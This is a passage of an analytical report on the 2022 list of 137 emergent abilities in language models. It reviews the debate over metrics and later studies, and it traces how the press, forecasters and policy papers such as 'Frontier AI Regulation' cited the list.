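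Wei's last example is chain-of-thought prompting, which lowers the scores of small models and raises those of large ones. Steady improvement in the accuracy of each step can explain this better than he allows. Suppose a model gets 10% of problems right when it answers directly, and each problem takes five steps to write out. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves only 3% of the problems this way, so the prompting lowers its score. At 80% per step it solves 33%, so the prompting raises its score (own calculations). The change from harm to benefit is real, but it doesn't require a jump in anything the model does.

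### Sharpness, ability and prediction

The metric argument is strongest against the claim that emergent abilities appear sharply. For tasks with long written answers, how sudden a rise looks depends heavily on the scoring rule, so calling an ability "emergent" is not very informative unless the metric is also given. The argument is much weaker for multiple-choice tasks, because the continuous metrics that made the jumps disappear may have been measuring confidence instead of knowledge. All the MMLU entries and many of the BIG-bench ones are multiple choice, so the argument probably explains fewer entries than the 92% figure implies.

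The criticism of the metrics has less effect on the claim that large models can do things that small ones can't. Read literally, "not present in smaller models" is false for the two arithmetic tasks, since even the smallest GPT-3 did better than chance on a long enough test. But a model that is right once in 3,000 tries is useless as a calculator, while the answers of one that is right 61% of the time are at least worth checking. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps rises smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who needs to get over the hurdle will care about the second.

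The argument about metrics partly weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the jumps. If a smooth quantity lies behind a jump, a forecaster could extrapolate it from the small models' outputs or probabilities, provided that the test is long enough. The forecaster must also know beforehand how that quantity translates into the score. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics after seeing the jumps and did not forecast the score of an untested model. Windows on Theory adds that many real tasks require several steps to succeed together, and that people often don't know what those steps are until someone has solved the task. In that case, a forecaster could predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

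## What later models and studies found about the listed tasks

Later researchers have re-tested MMLU more often than any other part of the list. It accounts for 51 of the 137 entries, but studies usually report only a single average score. In other studies, researchers trained models on their own tasks to test the ideas behind the list rather than its entries.

### Training loss instead of model size

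Du and colleagues, who objected to the Brier score, also proposed replacing model size with pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the text a model learns from. Besides their three main models, they trained 28 smaller ones with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They kept the text collection, architecture and method of splitting text into tokens the same. On 12 datasets, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size.

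On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), scores began to rise only once the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had similarly plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, a measure based on loss, on a set of Wikipedia articles. In the Gopher and Chinchilla model families, perplexity tracked training compute so closely that the plot could not show which better predicted MMLU scores.

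MMLU is the only one of the 12 datasets on the list. Du and colleagues tested their main models about every 43 billion tokens during training, and the flat stretch on MMLU still appeared with this more frequent testing. On RACE, a set of English reading exams, their models improved smoothly, whereas the Gopher family's score jumped between its two largest models, which have 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. The Gopher family offered only four sizes to compare, so the jump may be largely due to the gap between those two sizes.

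RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions, and both were tested with solved examples in the prompt. If learning the format were the only obstacle on MMLU, RACE scores should have stayed flat too. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder, because RACE supplies an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields. This is some evidence that the MMLU entries reflect more than a newly learned skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

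The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to Chinchilla or PaLM, because loss depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Loss can also fail to predict ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2026), describes work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the data.

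### How small a model can beat chance on MMLU

If performance depends on loss, a small model trained on enough text should be able to beat chance on MMLU. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did so after training on 3 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla model for which Wei lists 44 MMLU subjects as emergent has about 47 times as many parameters but was trained on less than half as many tokens.

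Its training took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP (own calculation), three times as much as the small Chinchilla model, which scored around 25%, and a twentieth as much as the large one. The result is compatible with the list if "scale" means training compute, because the model falls within the 66-fold compute gap between the two Chinchilla models. It contradicts the list only if the parameter counts are read as requirements.

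LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, is harder to reconcile with either reading. Du and colleagues point out that it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They attribute this to more and better-filtered training text.

Comparisons between models from different years need some caution. MMLU's questions come from free online sources, so a newer model may have seen some of them, with their answers, in training. The risk grows with the amount of training text. This matters less for Du and colleagues' comparisons, because all their models were trained on text from the same collection.

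### Taking away the solved examples

The BIG-bench entries depend on few-shot prompting, which works through in-context learning, where a model uses the examples in its input without any change to its parameters. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks to see what happens when the examples are removed.

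According to Berti and colleagues, models given no solved examples did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were "Hindu knowledge", which mainly requires memory, and "nonsense words grammar", which tests a feel for the form of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the emergent abilities that involve reasoning. They also argued that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

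The list includes Hindu knowledge but leaves out nonsense words grammar, because the 2022 annotators classed performance on the grammar task as smoothly increasing. At most 21 of the 22 tasks can therefore be on the list.

The study suggests that the list may contain fewer separate discoveries than entries, because if larger models become better at working out a task from examples, that improvement alone could raise scores on many tasks. This doesn't refute the entries, since Wei and colleagues defined these abilities as things a model can do when given solved examples, and testing a model without examples is a different test. In-context learning also isn't sufficient by itself, because a model that recognises from two examples that it should unscramble a word must still be able to do it.

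Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still hold, since newer models do far better on difficult exams in mathematics and science. That is a reason to repeat the experiment, but high scores alone don't answer Lu and colleagues' question. They don't show whether an ability came from the original training on text, from the extensive further training that newer models have had, or from examples in the prompt.

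### Luck in the training run

Cho proposed training each size of model several times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tried something close to this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not.

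Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. This probability rose gradually with size, but a graph with one model per size could still show a jump. The next table illustrates this with a task made up for this report, on which a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero.

| Model | Probability of a successful run | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
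| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A developer who trained each size once would have a 34% chance of seeing exactly two failures followed by two successes, which would look like a sharp threshold at the third size. The developer would also have a 25% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded (own calculations). An annotator might then decide that the task was unrelated to scale.

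The two groups in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were still visible under a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. There was also a real minimum size. No single-layer model learned to handle the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But this minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high.

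Zhao and colleagues then studied MMLU, the only benchmark in their study that was on the 2022 list. Training large models dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so they used two already trained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

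When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one group of versions scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better with the 10% mixture. A continuous measure again showed more than one group.

This supports the idea that luck can make a curve look sharp, but it explains less about Chinchilla than the shared use of MMLU suggests. The models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required format. Hendrycks and colleagues' original method compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so under it such a model would be expected to score about 25%, and much of the gap between the groups would disappear. In the experiment, chance affected whether a model relearned the format, while the Chinchilla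 entries record a rise from about 25% to much higher scores. The experiment's versions also share most of their parameters, so they are not fully independent training runs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks the random variation between seeds during training. It uses Pythia, a family of openly released models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at different times for different seeds, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task. This offers a mechanism for the jumps, but the largest of these models has only about a twentieth as many parameters as the smallest model Wei lists for a BIG-bench task.

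Comparing many finished models also averages out luck. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark as model size increased. The benchmarks included MMLU, TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, nine of which are on the 2022 list. Through these three benchmarks, the study covers 61 of the list's entries (own counts), more than any other study discussed here, but it uses only one average score for each benchmark.

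The study's smooth curves could come from pooling model families that each improve abruptly. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 10 billion and a third at 30 billion, the pooled curve rises gradually. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a universal threshold, which Wei and colleagues did not claim, than against a jump within one family.

### Why rare skills may need larger models

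Small models can often learn a task when trained on it directly, as BERT did with Word in Context. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigate whether competition between tasks during training explains why small models don't learn such tasks from ordinary text. They cite Wei's list among the claims that some abilities emerge only in larger models.

They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

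*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

All the constants are positive. *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. More text shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves *A*/*N*ᵅ unchanged. If the formula holds, training on more text can help a small model match a larger one only until the small model's loss approaches *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ. A low enough loss threshold would therefore require a minimum model size, which limits Du and colleagues' idea that size and text are interchangeable. Huang and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for extreme amounts of text, so they use it to motivate experiments and not as proof.

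In a simplified mathematical model, a network whose limited width leaves room for only *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both tasks the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first four features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth, and a network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. If the rare task makes up 12% of the data, its first feature ranks third, and a network with room for three can learn it (own illustration). Increasing a task's share of the data can therefore substitute for using a larger model.

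Small networks also tend to forget rare tasks. Each training step adjusts the parameters to fit the current batch of text. A small network never fully learns the common tasks, so training on them keeps changing the same parameters and erases what the network learned from the last rare example. Once a larger network has learned the common tasks, training on them changes the parameters less, so the network retains what it learns from rare examples and builds on it.

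Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo language models, whose recipe is public, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary training text. One was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. They held back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model could do well on them only by learning the rule.

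Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In another run, the researchers presented the same total number of examples in bursts separated by longer gaps, and the models learned less, as the forgetting explanation predicts. Neither task is on the list. The researchers also did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or small models trained on far more text than usual.

The explanation would fit an entry such as Persian question answering if Persian was rare in the training text. It would also help explain PaLM's advantage over larger models trained on less varied text. But nobody knows how often most of the listed tasks occurred in the training data of GPT-3 or PaLM, so the explanation remains untested for the entries on the list.

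### The order in which skills appear

If skills compete for room, models might acquire them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 91 tasks of their own, none from the list. Of these, 53 are simple, such as putting a word in uppercase or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb in uppercase, so "run" becomes "RUNNING".

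They followed models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. For each model they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs of models it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The 45 pairs come from ten models, although the paper's description mentions nine.)

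Copying appeared first, followed by making simple changes to text and extracting facts from a passage. Multi-step arithmetic appeared late. Composite tasks usually appeared at the same time as their parts or later, but in 22 of 76 comparisons a composite task appeared before at least one of its parts.

A stable order helps forecasters even if the exact timing is unknown, because it indicates which skills a model is likely to learn next. But the order depends on how Liu and colleagues define the moment of learning. When they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations fell substantially. They also scored answers by exact match, which makes tasks with longer answers seem to be learned later even if every token is equally easy, and this may account for part of the shared order.

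They could also reconstruct how a model's score on a composite task changed through training without testing the model on that task, using its scores on other tasks and the similarity of its internal activity across tasks. The average *R*² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. Because the method needs the other scores from the same point in training, a developer could use it to estimate what a model can do now, but not to predict what the next model will do.

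### Forecasts from smaller models

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, tries to predict abilities before they appear, but only within a single training run. Its rule gives a warning about 84% of the way to the point where an ability appears, so for an ability that appears at step 10,000, the warning would come around step 8,400. In three blind tests, with the rule fixed beforehand, its forecasts were correct in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 5 of 5 cases.

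There were no false alarms in 18 runs in which the researchers had deliberately prevented the ability from developing. That is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). A warning this late could help someone monitor a training run, but Google couldn't have used it to predict, before training began, what the largest PaLM could do.

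Two earlier methods address that harder problem. One is PassUntil, from a 2024 paper by Shengding Hu and colleagues, which runs a model on a question repeatedly until it answers correctly. Researchers can then measure a success rate as low as one in 3,000, which would otherwise appear as zero, and extrapolate it to larger models. This suits tasks with written answers, such as word unscrambling. It helps much less with the 51 MMLU subjects, where random guessing gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

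Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) instead trained small models directly on a task. According to Zhao and colleagues, the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. The size of that shift can help researchers estimate where the ability would appear without the extra training. Snell's team used four benchmarks, of which only MMLU was on the 2022 list, and in some cases could predict results for models with up to four times the compute. This is real progress toward predicting abilities that Wei called unpredictable, but the gaps in compute between the largest PaLM and Chinchilla models and the next largest in each family were much wider than that.

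### What happened to the flat tasks

Wei expected further scaling to produce more abilities, and the 45 flat tasks were the obvious candidates. One of them, "navigate", improved within months. The task gives a series of movements and asks whether they lead back to the starting point, so guessing gives 50%. The largest PaLM scored 55.3%. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported that its score rose to 67.0% after short extra training in restoring missing text.

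The extra training took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly as much as training the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 from scratch (own calculation), and did not change the number of parameters. In the ordinary sense, then, the improvement came from a better method and not from scale.

Tay and colleagues also re-tested at least 15 of the listed tasks. By this report's count, scores improved on 12 of the 14 tasks whose results are given below and got worse on two. Some changes were large, but most were only a few points.

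| Listed task | PaLM 540B | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 69.1% | 86.1% |
| Hyperbaton | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Geometric shapes | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| Physics questions | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| Unit interpretation | 47.0% | 51.0% |
| StrategyQA | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Vitaminc fact verification | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| Causal judgment | 65.3% | 68.4% |
| Understanding fables | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Crass AI | 97.7% | 100% |
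| Analogical similarity | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Identify odd metaphor | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| English proverbs | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| Logical sequence | 92.3% | 86.5% |

The table also shows how much the tasks labeled "emergent" differ. Before the extra training, PaLM had nearly mastered some of them, but it got fewer than one in twelve physics questions right. On hyperbaton, a two-choice test of natural adjective order, it scored only four points above chance.

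Navigate is one of six flat tasks that entered BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 (own count). The others include multistep arithmetic and "web of lies", in which the model works out who is telling the truth. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled BIG-Bench Hard, found that chain-of-thought prompting clearly improved results on several tasks whose curves had been flat under ordinary prompting. The models were the same, so the flat curves were partly due to the 2022 test conditions. However, the method helped only models that were already large.

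By 2025, BIG-Bench Hard was too easy to show differences between the best models. Mehran Kazemi and colleagues reported near-perfect scores on many of its tasks and replaced each task with a harder one to create BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Tasks that had been out of reach in 2022 were therefore close to solved about three years later, though by models that differed from PaLM in much more than size.

Results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus have changed even more. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Performance on the BIG-bench version was flat in 2022. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name.

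The two results are not directly comparable. ARC Prize uses its own puzzles and rules, and the models tested in 2022 answered immediately after a few examples. Berti and colleagues write that developers train more recent reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and that these models do much more computation on each problem when someone uses them. The horizontal axis of the 2022 graphs doesn't include that computation, because it counts only training.

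Wei's forecast was right in the sense that later models can do tasks that all earlier ones failed. The evidence that scale alone would have been enough is much weaker. The cleanest evidence is the 25 BIG-bench tasks credited to the largest PaLM, but those results were already on the list, so they don't test the forecast. A test would require training a still larger model the same way as PaLM and giving it the 45 flat tasks with the original prompts. Few developers would have a reason to pay for that now that better training methods are available.

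## How the list was cited in the press, forecasting and policy

Journalists, forecasters and policy researchers who write about emergent abilities mostly rely on the 2022 paper. Few of them cite Wei's list or mention the number 137. But the paper and the list share much of their evidence, so a weakness in one often affects claims based on the other.

### Press reports

The Decoder covered the number most directly. It credited the count to Wei, pointed readers to his post and followed his argument that so many new abilities made further scaling look worthwhile. It went further by suggesting that single cases might be curiosities but that "an accumulation of phase transitions suggests a possible qualitative leap". That inference works only if the 137 entries are separate events, but 51 of them come from one exam. The Decoder cautioned that nobody can easily estimate which abilities will come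 next.

*The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) reported that language models can produce "hundreds" of emergent abilities and that Rishi Bommasani had helped compile a list of "dozens" that was still growing. Neither figure is 137, and both are harder to trace. "Dozens" probably refers to the 2022 paper, which Bommasani co-wrote, but the description of a growing list seems to fit Wei's post better.

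According to the same article, BIG-bench's researchers found "breakthroughs", their word for sudden jumps, on about 5% of 204 tasks, or roughly ten (own calculation). Wei and his co-author used different criteria and labelled 67 BIG-bench tasks emergent. A journalist could therefore report that sudden jumps are rare in BIG-bench or that they occur on about a third of its tasks, depending on which count they cite.

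The article came out shortly before Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, but it already contains a hint of the dispute over metrics. Ethan Dyer of Google Research and his colleagues had also tried the emoji movie task, which is on Wei's list, in a multiple-choice format, and scores then rose more gradually.

Quanta Magazine's 2024 article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* is mostly about whether the jumps are real. It mentions that Wei compiled a list but doesn't give the number of abilities on it. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, says in the article that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replies that the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement,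 or when.

The article overstates one of the jumps by describing the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 as suddenly able to add. In Brown and colleagues' tests, that model got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right.

### Forecasting

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, makes the most developed forecasting argument from this evidence in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey he wrote partly for policymakers. He cites the 2022 paper and adapts Wei's chart of its data, which shows how scores on 202 BIG-bench tasks changed with scale. The 2022 paper's appendix has 210 tasks. The chart probably leaves out the ones that the annotators could not match to any type of curve, since there are exactly eight of them (own calculation).

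On some of the 202 tasks, scores rise gradually, and on others they jump, stay level, fall or go up and down. Bowman concludes that a company training a larger model is buying "a mystery box". The company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can make few confident predictions about which ones. This is a better argument than one based only on the 67 emergent tasks, because it holds however sharp the jumps are, as long as the curves vary and no one can tell beforehand which curve a task will follow.

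Bowman also writes that a model can often fail at a task consistently while a new model trained the same way at five or ten times the scale does well. The gaps in scale between the largest models in the LaMDA and PaLM families fit that description, but the gap between the two Chinchilla models behind the MMLU entries is far wider.

He also cites a forecasting competition that Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. Experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. After one year, the results were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. CSET adds that the predictions made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. The forecasters had apparently corrected for underestimating the pace of progress, at least over a single year.

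*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasted smooth overall progress with abrupt progress on specific tasks four months before *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* appeared in June 2022. Predictable overall gains make investing in larger models less risky, while the abrupt changes make it hard to know beforehand what those models will do. CSET lists five works that used "emergence" for such jumps before Wei and colleagues did. Wei's list added examples to an existing argument. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the contrast and calls the combination a source of risk, citing Bowman and *Predictability and Surprise*.

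### Policy papers

Few policy texts seem to cite the list itself. The clear exception is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. It calls for government oversight of "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

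The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through open release, copying or theft. The first problem makes the other two worse, because a developer can't build safeguards against an ability it doesn't know about, and the model may already have spread widely by the time someone finds the ability.

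Anderljung and colleagues draw on the list in the first step, where they write that researchers have repeatedly observed sudden gains in abilities as diverse as "modular arithmetic, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Farsi". They don't use the number 137 there. "Modular arithmetic" is a mistake for "modified arithmetic", perhaps from misreading a chart label such as "mod. arithmetic". Modular arithmetic is a different exercise and isn't on the list.

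Four references support that sentence: the 2022 paper, Wei's list, Wei's follow-up post and Bowman's survey. The first three are by Wei, and the chart in Bowman's survey uses data from the 2022 paper. All three examples come from BIG-bench. A reader who counts references will overestimate how many independent observations support the claim.

Anderljung and colleagues address the objection about metrics in an appendix. Like Wei, they reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They add that a forecaster has to choose a smooth measure before knowing which one will track the outcome, and that different choices may lead to different forecasts.

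They also mention in a footnote that Gopher and Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than forecasters had predicted. This shows that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but it is little evidence about whether abilities appear suddenly, because GPT-3 already scored well above chance when the benchmark came out.

Much of their case would hold even if no ability jumped at a particular scale. Developers can't test for every possible task, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as further training, better prompts or access to a search engine. Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

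Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold of training compute as a simple way to decide which models to regulate, for example 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40 times what the largest PaLM used (own calculation). An advantage is that developers can work out a model's training compute before training starts. But the list includes tasks on which the smaller PaLM models succeeded where models trained with more compute had failed, so compute alone is an unreliable guide to individual abilities. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute, and they suggest that the threshold could fall over time.

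The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, cites the 2022 paper for examples of abilities that showed no improvement until models reached a certain scale and then improved rapidly. It then adds that "the interpretation of these examples is contested" and cites Schaeffer and colleagues. It concludes that, whichever interpretation is right, nobody can currently predict reliably which specific abilities a model will gain from more compute.

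The discussion paper also has a chart in which average performance on BIG-bench and MMLU improves with training compute. Most of Wei's entries come from these two benchmarks, so performance on the same tests can look predictable on average but surprising on individual tasks.

CSET's explainer, also written for policymakers, discusses the 2022 paper at length but doesn't mention the number 137. It separates two meanings of "emergence" that other texts often mix. In the older sense, nearly everything a neural network can do is emergent, because nobody programs it in directly. The newer sense covers only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

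The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) tells policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have dangerous abilities mostly absent from the best current ones. But it names no study and doesn't mention the dispute over metrics, although Schaeffer and colleagues had published on it almost a year earlier. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that rapidly began to give weight to king safety in its evaluations after 32,000 steps of training. That change occurred while one system was being trained, so it isn't evidence about what happens when developers build a larger one.

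Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of the state's governor. Its executive summary does not discuss sudden abilities, even though two contributors, Bommasani and Percy Liang, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The summary recommends outside testing of models and a system for reporting harm after release, much as Anderljung and colleagues had done. The main reasons it gives are the lack of public information about AI companies' practices and the fact that even well-designed policies can't prevent every harm.

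The table shows what each text relies on when it discusses sudden abilities.

| Text | Main source for sudden abilities | Dispute over metrics |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Wei's list and the 2022 paper | written too early |
| Quanta Magazine, 2023 | BIG-bench and interviews | written too early |
| Quanta Magazine, 2024 | BIG-bench and the 2022 paper | main subject |
| Bowman | the 2022 paper | written too early |
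| Anderljung and colleagues | Wei's list, his follow-up post, the 2022 paper and Bowman | answered in an appendix |
| UK government | the 2022 paper | acknowledged, with a reference |
| CSET | the 2022 paper | discussed at length |
| Center for AI Policy | none named | not mentioned |

### What changed in the retelling

Some writers credit the number to the wrong work. AI Tower's *Emergent Capabilities*, an unsigned web page, attributes "137 distinct tasks" to "Wei et al. (2022)", which is the peer-reviewed paper. The number comes from Wei's post, so the mistake makes an informal tally look peer-reviewed. The page is also wrong to call all 137 entries tasks, because twelve are prompting methods.

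According to the same page, accuracy on three-digit arithmetic exceeds 90% in models with more than 10 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored far below that.

People who cite the list also tend to count exam subjects and prompting methods as abilities. The Decoder says that abilities show up in questions on microeconomics, conceptual physics and medicine, which are sections of MMLU. The Center for AI Policy counts solving multi-step problems "when encouraged to think step by step" among the new capabilities of AI systems. Wei's wording encourages this interpretation in both cases, because he put subjects, tasks and methods under one heading and counted them in one total.

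The most consequential change in meaning concerns prediction. Wei and colleagues say in their abstract that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models", which rules out one method of forecasting. But they also call emergence "an unpredictable phenomenon" in the same abstract, without limiting the claim to that method, so the change starts in the original paper.

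TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (2022) quotes a passage from the paper's first version that uses "unpredictable" in yet another sense. The passage calls few-shot tasks unpredictable because developers don't explicitly include them in training and probably don't know the full range of tasks a model can do. This concerns what developers set out to teach, so it would be true even if every score rose in a straight line.

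Later writers often omit these limits. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) refers to "the impossibility of predicting the abilities that will be developed by larger models". The UK government's wording, that nobody can currently make such predictions reliably, is much easier to defend because it does not rule out methods that use results from other model families or the loss on each answer.

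Texts that cite the evidence can also make it sound stronger or weaker than their sources did. *Emergence* says that the 2022 paper made the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous", although Wei and colleagues called their own definition potentially subjective. CSET reports that the House Science Committee in the US Congress described the 2022 paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", but Schaeffer and colleagues had challenged only how sudden and unpredictable the jumps were.

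### From benchmark tasks to dangerous abilities

In their Stanford HAI article, Wei and Bommasani asked whether new risks, as well as new abilities, might emerge in future models, and left the question open. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* says bluntly that if nobody can predict what larger models will be able to do, those models could acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning". It cites Schaeffer and colleagues for this, though their main argument is that the jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric.

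None of the 137 entries is a dangerous ability in itself (own reading). The closest are the MMLU exams in virology and computer security and the BIG-bench task on debugging code. The inference from the list to dangerous abilities is therefore an analogy. If one model can fail at proverbs and word puzzles and the next succeed, perhaps the same can happen with designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

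The analogy has some support. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent, so there is no obvious reason for harmful ones to be an exception. Useful and harmful skills also overlap. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model able to help people write and debug code can also help them find security flaws, although defenders could use the same skill to fix them.

Many harmful projects also require a long series of steps, and the success rate on such tasks rises most steeply as a model gets better at each step. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. The attack will succeed in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in 36% (own illustration). Someone who ran the attack 20 times with the weaker model would have a 79% chance of seeing no success and might conclude that the model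 was harmless.

The same example also supports the other side, because a tester who scored each step separately would see 80% and have plenty of warning. But the tester would have to know what the steps are, and CSET doubts that this will be easy for the most worrying tasks. It points to an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time didn't seem to help. It is hard to say what smooth measure on smaller models would predict when a future model will help.

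A low success rate is not necessarily safe either. An attacker who can try 100 times with the weaker model has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once (own calculation). Anderljung and colleagues are right that exact success is often what matters, but if an attacker can keep trying, the danger may begin well before the score jumps.

The best argument against the inference is that a warning can come after a model is trained but before it is released. The list is evidence about what people could have known before training a model, but it doesn't show that they would have missed an ability before releasing it. Every task entry exists because someone tested a finished model and noticed that it did well. A developer who is surprised by a result in the laboratory can still add safeguards or withhold the model, provided that the right test exists.

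That condition may not hold. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out the biological weapons trials. Evaluations can also generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failed attempt may just mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

The twelve prompting methods are the oddest part of the total but the most relevant to policy. Bowman points out that people discovered GPT-3's capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning only several months after its wide release. Anyone who had used ordinary prompts to test the model for dangerous abilities before release could have underestimated it. The policy argument depends on documented cases like this, in which an ability went unnoticed until after release, and the BIG-bench and MMLU entries don't provide one. However, this case is about late discovery in an existing model,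 which would be just as worrying if performance improved smoothly with scale.

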